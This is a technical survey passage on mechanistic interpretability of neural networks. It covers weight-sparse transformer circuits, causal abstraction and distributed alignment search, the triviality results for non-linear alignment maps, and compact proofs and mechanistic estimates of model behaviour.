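In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) object that a circuit of learned features may reflect the researchers' choice of features as well as the model's mechanism. They instead train a transformer whose actual parts can be interpreted. After every training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

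The researchers trained sparse models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a set level of performance when everything else was replaced with its average activation. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary, *dense* models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

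One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, each a single weight. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. This explanation describes individual weights, whereas the one for GPT-2 small describes only whole heads.

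Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is flat or nested (a list inside another list). It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. A long list should dilute the average and so cause errors. Gao and colleagues found that the full model does fail on long nested lists, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment can cause the opposite error. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. The failure on long lists is stronger evidence than the pruned circuit's score, because the researchers derived it from the mechanism and then found it in models they had not pruned.

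*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) takes the idea further by testing whether single weights have a meaning outside any chosen task. It examines one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, the dense model Pythia-70M, and a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories. In the sparse models, but not the dense ones, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually.

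Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed number of parameters, making the weights sparser also makes the model less capable. Larger models ease this trade-off, but the researchers could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. Even in their small models, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

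A sparse model might still help explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two at each layer. They changed the activation that records the type of quotation mark in the sparse model, then sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary.

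## Second view: show which algorithm the network carries out

The same parts can fit more than one algorithm, as the max network showed. Some researchers therefore want an explanation to state a simple algorithm and show that the network carries it out.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make the philosophical case for this view in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They ask us to imagine that neuroscientists could record and alter every neuron in a brain. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued that this access would still leave us far from explaining thought, because a good explanation describes the brain's computations at a higher level than its neurons. People who study artificial networks already have this access, so they can find out what else an explanation needs.

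Geiger, Harding and Icard start from the idea, familiar from Woodward, that an explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different. An algorithm shows this for its intermediate steps. If a network follows the algorithm, changing the activations that correspond to a step should have the same effect as changing that step in the algorithm. They assume that computational explanations are causal explanations, and note that some philosophers disagree, but don't argue the point.

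### Matching interventions

The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. Someone might guess that it adds the first two to get a sum S, then adds the third. On the input [1, 3, 5], S would be 4 and the output 9. On [4, 5, 6], S would be 9. Replacing the 4 in the first calculation with this 9 would change the output to 9 + 5 = 14. To test the guess, a researcher looks for a part of the network that plays the role of S, copies its activation from the second run into the first, and checks whether the network outputs 14.

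*Causal abstraction* makes this test general. Let L be the network and H the *high-level model*, a simple causal model such as the adding procedure above. We need a function τ that translates a complete state of the network into a state of H, and a function ω that translates interventions on the network into interventions on H. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i in the set we consider,

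τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

On the left, we run the network under the intervention and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and run the high-level model. The two results must agree. Supplying an input also counts as an intervention, so the condition covers ordinary runs too.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement doesn't show where in the network each high-level variable is. A *constructive* abstraction shows this by dividing the network's variables into groups that don't overlap, with one group for each high-level variable and a leftover group that the high-level model leaves out. For each high-level variable, a separate function computes its value from the activations in its group.

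### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with a task from psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, but most other animals tested on it have not learned it. Some researchers have argued that it requires symbolic reasoning.

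An obvious algorithm has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. It sets B₁ to 1 if A₁ = A₂ and to 0 otherwise, sets B₂ in the same way from A₃ and A₄, and answers yes if B₁ = B₂. The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units, and one output. Each layer multiplies the previous one, written as a row, by a matrix and replaces negative results with zero. The matrices are:

```
W₁ =   1  −1   0   0      W₂ =   1  −1   1   0      W₃ =   1
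      −1   1   0   0             1  −1   1   0             1
       0   0   1  −1            −1   1   0   1            −0.99
       0   0  −1   1            −1   1   0   1            −0.99
```

An output of 0 means yes and a positive output means no.

In the first hidden layer, units 1 and 2 hold x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, with negative values set to zero. Their sum, p, is 0 if x₁ and x₂ match and 1 if they don't. Units 3 and 4 do the same for the second pair, with sum q. The second hidden layer computes p − q, q − p, p and q, again with negative values set to zero, and the output is |p − q| − 0.99(p + q), or zero if this is negative. The output is therefore 0 when p and q are equal and 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 when they differ.

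We can therefore match B₁ with units 1 and 2 of the first hidden layer, and B₂ with units 3 and 4. Each variable is 1 when its two units are equal. The second hidden layer belongs to the leftover group. The table shows two ordinary runs and one interchange intervention. In the intervention, the network processes the first input, called the *base*, but units 1 and 2 are set to the values they have when the network processes the second input, called the *source*.

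| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input (1, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | no |
| Source input (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | no |
| Base, with units 1 and 2 from the source | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | yes |

The algorithm gives the same answers. For the base input, B₁ is 0 and B₂ is 1, so it outputs no. Replacing B₁ with its value from the source, 1, makes the two variables equal, and the output becomes yes. Neither input gives this answer by itself, so the network must be combining a result from one run with a result from the other.

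The agreement between the algorithm and the network depends on the inputs being 0 or 1. On the input (200, 0, 1, 0), neither pair matches and the answer should be yes, but the output is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, which means no. So an algorithm can describe a network perfectly on one set of inputs and fail on another.

### Scoring a partial match

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. For the network above, the correct alignment has an IIA of 100%.

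Suppose instead that we matched B₁ with unit 1 alone. If the first pair of the base input is (0, 1), the mismatch shows up in unit 2, so replacing unit 1 doesn't remove it. The network gives the predicted answer in 176 of the 256 possible combinations of base and source, for an IIA of 69%. Guessing would score 50%. An alignment that misses half of a variable can therefore score well above chance, so such a score doesn't show that we have found the right units.

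### Variables spread over several neurons

The worked example is unusually tidy because each variable has its own units. In a trained network, several variables may share the same neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a tiny network that outputs true only if both its inputs are 1. Its hidden units are

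h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it outputs true if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. We might guess that h₁ carries the first input and h₂ the second. To test this, take the base input (0, 1) and replace h₁ with its value on the source input (1, 1). If the guess is right, both inputs now count as 1 and the output should be true. But h₁ becomes 0.60, h₂ stays at 0.94, and their sum of 1.54 is too small.

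The guess fails because each unit mixes both inputs. The weights rotate the input vector by 20°, so rotating the hidden vector back by 20° gives two coordinates that equal x₁ and x₂. If we swap the first of these coordinates and then rotate the vector forward by 20° again, the network outputs true. The hidden layer therefore encodes both variables, but along directions that don't line up with single neurons.

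A function that translates activations into the values of high-level variables is an *alignment map*. Here it first rewrites the activations in new coordinates and then reads each variable from its own coordinates. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for a suitable rotation automatically:

1. Run the network on a base and a source input, and store the activations of one layer from each run.
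2. Multiply both activation vectors by a rotation matrix R.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
4. Undo the rotation and run the rest of the network.
5. Make the corresponding swap in the high-level model, compare the two outputs, and adjust R to reduce the mismatch.

The search repeats these steps for many pairs of inputs. Training changes only R, not the network's weights or the high-level model. Researchers have to choose the layer and the number of coordinates, k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version called Boundless DAS that also learns k.

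### Testing a trained network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to the task of comparing two pairs, which they call hierarchical equality. This time each object was a random vector, and a network with three layers learned the task from examples. It answered perfectly on objects that it had not seen in training. They then compared it with three high-level models, all of which solve the task:

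- One computes whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, and compares the results.
- One computes only whether the left pair matches, and does the rest in a single step.
- One copies the first object and does everything else in a single step.

The table gives the IIA for a network with 16 neurons per layer and the largest set of coordinates tried. The last column shows the best result from a search over groups of neurons without rotation.

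| High-level model | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Groups of neurons, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | 100% | 57% | 50% | 60% |
| Left relation only | 90% | 56% | 50% | 64% |
| First object | 52% | 53% | 51% | 50% |

The first algorithm matches the first layer perfectly, but only after a rotation. A researcher who looked only at groups of neurons would have concluded that the network worked in some other way. The high score for the left relation doesn't contradict the match, because a network that computes both relations also computes the left one. These scores are the best of three runs, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues measured them on the same data they had used to find the rotation, so they may be somewhat inflated.

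The researchers also checked whether the coordinates for "the left pair matches" just stored the two objects for later layers to compare. They searched within those coordinates for the identity of the first object and got an IIA of 51%, which is about chance. So by the first layer, these coordinates seem to store whether the left pair matches, but not which objects are in it.

A second experiment shows why they needed this check. They trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, as in "a man in a taxi" and "a man in a car". DAS found coordinates for whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 100%. But these coordinates split almost perfectly into one part for the first word and another for the second. Swapping them therefore replaced one pair of words with another, and later layers could still have worked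 out the relation from the new pair. A perfect IIA didn't show that the network had already computed the relation.

### When an activation represents something

Geiger, Harding and Icard use Jacqueline Harding's three criteria to decide when we are justified in saying that units represent something. Units 3 and 4 in the worked example meet all three for "the second pair matches". They carry this information, because they are equal exactly when the pair matches. The network uses the information, because its answer depends on it. The units can also misrepresent the pair, because if we make them unequal when the pair matches, the network treats it as a mismatch.

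On this view, activations get their meaning from their causal role, which the high-level model describes. After a rotation, a direction or region in activation space may carry the meaning. This is more abstract than a neuron but still easy to specify.

Misrepresentation is harder to establish in a network that only approximately follows the algorithm. Suppose the network treats one mismatched pair as a match and gives a wrong answer. We would like to say that it misrepresents the pair, but a more complicated algorithm that includes this exception would fit the network better, and by that algorithm the network makes no mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that we must sometimes prefer an algorithm that fits less well if we want to speak of misrepresentation. They suggest that a simpler algorithm may be a better guide to other cases, or that the wider system may treat the answer as an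 error and correct it. IIA can't justify this preference, because the algorithm with the exception scores higher.

### Can any network match any algorithm?

DAS was able to find the algorithm for hierarchical equality because it allowed rotations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit us to rotations, however, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if we allow any alignment map that doesn't lose information. They proved that almost any network then matches any algorithm for its task. The theorem has five assumptions:

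- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them. This is true of all finite texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so each layer preserves all the information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has activations that would produce it.
- The network is large enough, and has its layers in a suitable order, to give every variable of the algorithm a place. Each layer must also have at least one neuron to spare.
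- The network solves the task.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models with large vocabularies seem to satisfy it in practice.

The proof uses the alignment map like a lookup table. Consider one layer and an algorithm with a single variable B. Because the layer's activations identify the input, the map can look up the input, calculate B, and write its value in one coordinate. The remaining coordinates record which input it was. Now suppose we swap in B = 1 during a run on an input for which B is 0. No ordinary run produces this combination, but the map must still turn it back into activations, and the definition doesn't restrict which ones. We can therefore choose unused activations that happen to make the rest of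 the network give the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer and ensures that each layer preserves the values of earlier variables.

A map like this contains the algorithm itself. The network only has to preserve its input and be able to produce every output. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

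They therefore replaced the rotation with a *reversible network*, which can learn complicated non-linear maps and run them backwards. On hierarchical equality, rotations gave the same pattern as before, with scores dropping sharply in the third layer. With a reversible network, the algorithm for both relations and the algorithm for the left relation each scored close to 100% in every layer, so the pattern that had seemed to show where the network computes each relation disappeared.

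The most flexible maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on hierarchical equality in networks with random weights, which had not learned anything. In tests of Pythia language models of several sizes on indirect object identification, the IIA was 100% even for models with random weights. The algorithm for this task had one variable, which records the order of the names. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task. They are in a way a worse problem for causal abstraction than the theorem is, since an untrained model has no ability for the algorithm to explain.

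Only the algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the information was present and that the reversible network was too small to use it. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that reversible networks could not learn the maps that the theorem guarantees, but among the equality algorithms this is true only of the one that copies the first object.

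Geiger, Wu and colleagues had seen a milder version of the problem in 2023. They found that DAS could not raise the IIA of small random networks, and took this as reassurance that it can't create new behaviour from random structure. But DAS could raise IIA when the hidden layer was much larger than the input, which suggests that even rotations can exploit random structure when there is enough of it.

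### An older argument about rocks and programs

Philosophers had already discussed a similar problem. One early account held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping matches the system's states to the computation's states in the right order. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this account makes implementation trivial, because if any mapping will do, we can label the successive states of almost any object, even a rock, as the steps of almost any program.

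David Chalmers replied that the account needs stricter conditions. Each component of a computation's state must correspond to a part of the physical system. The parts must also affect one another as the components do, including in situations that never arise. A rock with labelled states would fail, because altering one of its parts wouldn't have the effect the program requires.

Causal abstraction already requires variables to have separate places and interventions to have the right effects. The new theorem shows that the result is still trivial under these conditions if the choice of places is unrestricted. As Geiger, Harding and Icard recognise, this makes the theorem a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's.

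They also point out that the result is hard to dismiss if we care only about control. Even a strange alignment map lets us change the network's activations to get the effect the algorithm predicts. If explaining a network just means knowing how to do this, then the map explains the network. Most people would still say that a network with random weights doesn't identify indirect objects, so they must want something more from an explanation than control.

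### Allowing only simple maps

An obvious reply is to allow only simple alignment maps, such as rotations or other linear maps. This restriction fits a common hypothesis that networks represent variables as directions or flat subspaces, and it has some experimental support. During training, the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the largest tested Pythia model's ability to identify indirect objects, so these maps seemed to be detecting something that training had produced. A large reversible network used as the alignment map scored almost perfectly from the start.

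Sutter and colleagues share the intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that these maps too were partly learning the task. The same problem came up earlier with *probes*, small models trained to read properties from a network's activations. A powerful probe could learn the property by itself. Researchers proposed various ways to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity but never agreed on one.

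Allowing only linear maps could also exclude correct explanations. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as the length of the vector along that direction, so no linear map can separate the two. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model represents non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for non-linear representation is stronger. Part of the disagreement is about what "linear" means. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, but some researchers count this as linear because the circle lies in a plane.

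A more serious problem is that linear maps can find variables that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment in which a neuron is added to a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The neuron records whether the subject is masculine or feminine, but it isn't connected to anything later in the network, so the model's behaviour stays the same.

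For example, let g be the new neuron, with value −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". Let s be an existing direction that controls the verb, so that the model prefers "are" when s is positive and "is" when it is negative. Both words are singular, so s = −1 for both. The alignment map changes the coordinates to u = g and v = s − g, which is linear and loses no information. Suppose the base sentence has "man" and the source has "woman". The base has v = 0, and we replace its u with the source's value, 1. Translating back gives g = 1 and s = u + v = 1, so the model now prefers "are". Gender appears to control the number of the verb, although the gender neuron has no effect on anything. The alignment map created this connection by defining v so that changing u while keeping v fixed also changes s.

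Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. They prove that a linear map can create one whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can also create one. In the example, a rotation by 45° is enough if g takes the values −2 and +2.

The researchers then looked for parasite features in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. In Pythia-1b, they made the verb singular or plural depending on the subject's gender, a rule that English doesn't have. In Llama-3.1-8B, they studied sums of two-digit numbers. A plausible algorithm has a variable for carrying the one. In 27 + 64 = 91, replacing this variable with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer to 81. The researchers didn't find such a variable with rotations alone,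 but they did with the slightly more flexible map.

Further tests suggested that the model didn't use it. Removing the two coordinates lowered accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of coordinates left it at about 99.1% on average. This test alone isn't conclusive, because other parts of the model might have taken over, as backup heads do. But the direction along which sums with a carry differed from sums without one was also at right angles to the direction that the answer depended on. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the two directions were not at right angles, and ordinary sentences already lay in the region that produced their verb.

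These results show that a high IIA with a linear map is not enough to establish that a model uses a variable. In terms of Harding's criteria, the supposed carry variable has the information and can control the output, but there is little sign that the model uses it on ordinary sums. IIA can't detect this, because it measures only what happens under intervention. The results don't show that earlier findings with DAS are parasites, because the maps came from a slightly larger class than DAS normally uses, and rotations had weaker effects in both tasks.

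### Requiring the explanation to predict new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, with unrestricted maps, a network implements any algorithm for its task in a minimal sense, but they deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does.

They illustrate this with a second circuit for comparing pairs. It computes B₁, whether the first pair matches, and computes the final answer D directly from all four inputs. It has no variable for B₂, whether the second pair matches, but we can recover B₂ from B₁ and D because the second pair matches exactly when B₁ and D are equal. With a suitable translation, the circuit therefore implements the original algorithm. But the interventions become awkward. To set B₁ to 0 while leaving B₂ alone, we must also replace the rule for D with one that depends only on the second pair. Many people would say this circuit doesn't really use the algorithm.

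Geiger, Harding and Icard trace this reaction to what we usually want from an explanation, which is to know what a system will do on inputs we haven't tried, or after further training. Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If she does it by judging each pair separately, she should manage a pair of arrows as soon as she can tell up from down. If she fails, we would conclude that she had no general idea of sameness, or only one that works for faces. An algorithm supports such predictions when the system can apply the same steps to new inputs, which a contrived map gives us no reason to expect.

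In work by Huang and colleagues from 2025, variables found with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on altered tasks. One such task is to judge whether a price lies between two numbers. The price might be in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The currency doesn't affect the comparison, but it could confuse a model that hadn't learned the general procedure.

The experiments with flexible maps partly support this reply. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained an alignment map for indirect objects on some names and tested it on others, the IIA was low, apparently because the map had learned about particular names. On hierarchical equality, however, they measured IIA on new inputs throughout, and random networks still scored over 80%. The parasite features also worked on held-out examples. A test on more examples of the same kind is therefore too weak. The new cases have to differ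 in some way that the map could not have learned from the old ones, and the theory gives no standard for how different they must be.

Predicting the network's ordinary answers is also not enough. Every algorithm that solves the task gives the right answer on every input, so all of them predict the network equally well wherever it is right. Their predictions differ only for interventions and the network's mistakes. The bracket-closing circuit in the previous section, for example, correctly led researchers to expect mistakes on long lists.

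Geiger, Harding and Icard also argue in their reply that the quality of an explanation depends on what we want to predict. If we only want to explain one fixed pattern of inputs and outputs in one network, they find it hard to imagine what we could need beyond an abstraction with some translation. The theorem then applies in full, and any algorithm that produces the pattern would count as an explanation. For broader questions, they expect the right limits on alignment maps to depend on the task, the kind of system and how the system learns.

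## Third view: an explanation should support a proof or an estimate

On the third view, the purpose of an explanation is to let us learn something about a network's behaviour with less work than running it on every input. Similarly, anyone who understands why long multiplication works knows that it will give the right product of any two 100-digit numbers, without trying them all. The alignment maps that can match a network to any algorithm would not save this work, because they act like lookup tables.

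### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues use explanations to prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy. They write a *verifier*, a program that takes the network's weights and returns a number b, and prove that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) writes the verifier as V(θ, E), where θ stands for the weights and E for the explanation, which the programmer uses to decide what the verifier can skip. If the explanation is wrong, b still can't exceed the true accuracy, but it will probably be low.

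We can then compare explanations by their *tightness*, which is the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy, and by the number of arithmetic operations the verifier performs, which we use as a proxy for the length of the proof. A program that always returns 0 needs almost no computation but has a tightness of 0, while one that runs the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but usually needs far too much computation.

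To guarantee a network's accuracy, we have to assume the worst about any part that our explanation leaves out. For example, the max network outputs the larger of h1 and h2, which are both copies of its input x. Suppose the correct output is x and our explanation covers only h1. At x = 1, the output is 1 whatever h2 does. At x = 0, the output would be wrong if h2 were 1, so we can guarantee an accuracy of only 50%. Once we add that h2 also copies the input, the guarantee rises to 100%.

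Gross and colleagues call this a *pessimal ablation*, because it gives the unexplained parts whatever values do the most harm. This avoids having to choose a kind of ablation, a choice that had a large effect on the scores of the circuit for indirect objects. But the worst case may be much worse than anything the network really does.

### A transformer that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues tried this on transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no feed-forward layers. They trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92%. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, few enough to check them all, but with a vocabulary of 50,000, even four positions would give about 6 × 10¹⁸.

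The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's attention by about 3.4, so a number larger by 10 gets over 200,000 times as much. The margin is smaller when the numbers are close. If the input is one 40 and three 39s, the 40 gets only about 53% of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers set the part of the attention scores that depends on position to zero, the average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. A direct path from the last number to the output bypasses the head, but it contributes very little.

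The first reduction in computation comes from splitting the network into these paths. Because attention takes a weighted average, the researchers can show that the network fails on an input only if it also fails on a simpler one. The simpler input has the same largest number and the same last number, and at most one other number fills the remaining places. For (3, 17, 40, 25), the simpler inputs include (3, 3, 40, 25) and (17, 17, 40, 25). The verifier therefore considers at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of largest, last and other number, with a few variants of each, and assumes the worst about their order. This takes about 4 million times fewer operations than running every input and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%. The guaranteed figure is lower than the true accuracy because the verifier counts an input as a failure whenever one of its simpler inputs might fail.

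The next reduction in computation uses the explanation of attention. Numbers far below the largest get so little attention that it hardly matters which ones they are. The verifier can therefore treat them as a group, assume the worst case for what the head copies from them, and go through pairs of numbers instead of triples. It also assumes the worst case for the direct path. This reduces the number of operations by about another factor of 16, but lowers the guarantee to 70.2%.

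Much of the loss comes from combining worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose two parts of a network contribute f and g to the margin by which the right answer wins, and both depend on the same number y:

| | f | g | Smallest possible margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | 10 | between −1 and 1 | 9 |
| y = 2 | 0 | between 9 and 11 | 9 |

The margin is always at least 9. But if we take the smallest f and the smallest g separately, we get 0 − 1 = −1, as though y were 2 and 1 at the same time. The researchers avoid this by adding g's average for each y to f before looking for the minimum. That sum is always 10, and the rest of g varies only between −1 and 1, so the bound is 9. To use this trick, they had to know which parts of the network barely vary with which inputs. Without the trick, the guarantee for the transformers was 34.9% instead of 70.2%.

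The researchers also tried to simplify the table of attention scores, which has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. Almost all of the table follows a single pattern, in which the score depends only on the size of the number attended to. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. They replaced the table with this pattern and bounded the error from omitting the rest.

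| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Split into paths, check triples | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Group small numbers, check pairs | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Also use a single pattern for attention | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the leftover error | 28.4% | 2²² | 2¹² |

The table gives averages over the 151 transformers, with operations and unexplained numbers rounded to powers of two. The last column counts the numbers we would still have to look up if we accepted the structure the proof assumes. Running the model on every input assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 output scores unexplained for each of 16,777,216 inputs, about a billion in all. Shorter proofs generally left fewer numbers unexplained, which supports the idea that understanding shortens proofs. The single pattern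 didn't reduce the number of operations at this size. Gross and colleagues had also found no efficient way to check the copying, which is a step in every one of these proofs.

They compared 102 proof strategies. Among the proofs that used the single pattern, the guarantee tended to be tighter for transformers whose attention followed the pattern more closely. In the kind of proof where this was clearest, the strength of the pattern accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness. So the tightness of the guarantee seems to measure how well an explanation fits.

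The guarantee also depends on how good the researchers are at proving things. The last two rows of the table use the same explanation of the same networks, but a better way of bounding the errors more than doubles the guarantee. Anyone comparing two explanations therefore has to put similar effort into both proofs.

### Why small errors ruin the guarantee

In the one-layer network that Gross and colleagues studied, the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. When they simplified each matrix separately, each simplification introduced only a small error. But the worst-case combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

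Suppose 10,000 unexplained parts each raise or lower an output score by 0.01. If they all push in the same direction, the score changes by 100. If their directions are independent, the typical change is √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. A proof has to allow for a change of 100 unless we can show that some of the errors cancel. In a deep network, later layers may also amplify the errors from earlier ones. Gross and colleagues suspect that even when such errors don't build up, there is often no short explanation of why.

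Researchers have since used such bounds to compare rival accounts of how small networks do group arithmetic, but this doesn't solve the problem for large networks. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with the typical case, which means giving up the guarantee.

### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also funded the work on compact proofs, wants a *mechanistic estimate* of a network's average output, worked out from the weights and not from a sample of runs. The method starts by assuming that quantities are independent unless we know of a reason why they aren't. Such an argument is *heuristic*, because it may be wrong and we revise it when we find more structure.

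ARC is mainly interested in rare and disastrous outputs. *Competing with sampling* describes a program that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find this, but roughly 3 million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately. The answer depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If we then discovered that the second condition holds whenever the first does, our estimate would rise by a factor of a million, to 10⁻¹².

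We can work through an estimate for a single neuron by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Two units compute

h₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂  h₂ = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂

and the neuron outputs h₁ + h₂ if this is positive and 0 otherwise. If a normally distributed sum has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the neuron's average output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ.

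1. Each unit has a variance of 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If we assume that the units are independent, their sum has a variance of 2. Then σ = 1.41, and we estimate an average output of 0.56.
2. The weights show that the units share their inputs. Their covariance is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, so the variance of the sum is 2 + 2 × 0.96 = 3.92. Then σ = 1.98, and our estimate becomes 0.79, which is exactly right apart from rounding.

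Alternatively, we could run the neuron on N random inputs and average the outputs. The variance of the neuron's output is about 1.34, so the expected squared error would be 1.34/N. Our first estimate has a squared error of about 0.05, and sampling would need about 26 runs to match it. Our second estimate has no error. Both take roughly as much arithmetic as one or two runs, so both are more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation.

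ARC wants to meet this standard for every network. Given enough time to run the network N times, the estimate's expected squared error should be at most the variance of the output divided by N. The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that a mechanistic method can always do this if it is given a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of the network's weights. ARC aims only to match sampling because some of a network's behaviour may have no structure to exploit. It expects a method that always matches sampling to do much better than that on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

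"Mechanistic" has no formal definition here. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of ARC's researchers, describes it as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and our default estimate of its average output is 0. We try 100 inputs and the output is always 1. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic method would count those 100 outputs but keep the default of 0 for all the other inputs, and so put the average at about 0.0001.

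If the network always outputs 1, sampling gives the right answer and the mechanistic estimate is badly wrong. ARC replies that there must then be a short explanation of why, and that the method would give the right answer given that explanation. The approach therefore depends on whether such explanations exist and whether anyone can find them.

### Results so far

The best results are for untrained networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied stacks of feed-forward layers whose inputs follow a normal distribution. Their method extends the calculation for the single neuron by describing each layer's activations with *cumulants*, a series of statistics that begins with the means and covariances. The higher cumulants measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution.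 The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, up to a chosen order, and leaves out the higher ones.

Wu and colleagues prove that sampling needs more computation than their method by a factor proportional to the network's width, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, but they expect it to extend to others. They also tested networks with 256 neurons per layer, using 17 billion random inputs to find the true averages. For the same number of operations, the best versions of their method outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and between 10 and 100 with four. With eight, the same versions became worse than sampling when they included cumulants up to the fourth order, the highest tested.

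The method did especially well on rare events. In networks with four hidden layers, Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a neuron's input would exceed 3, using about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event with a probability below 1 in 5,695. The mechanistic estimate still had a relative error of under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that.

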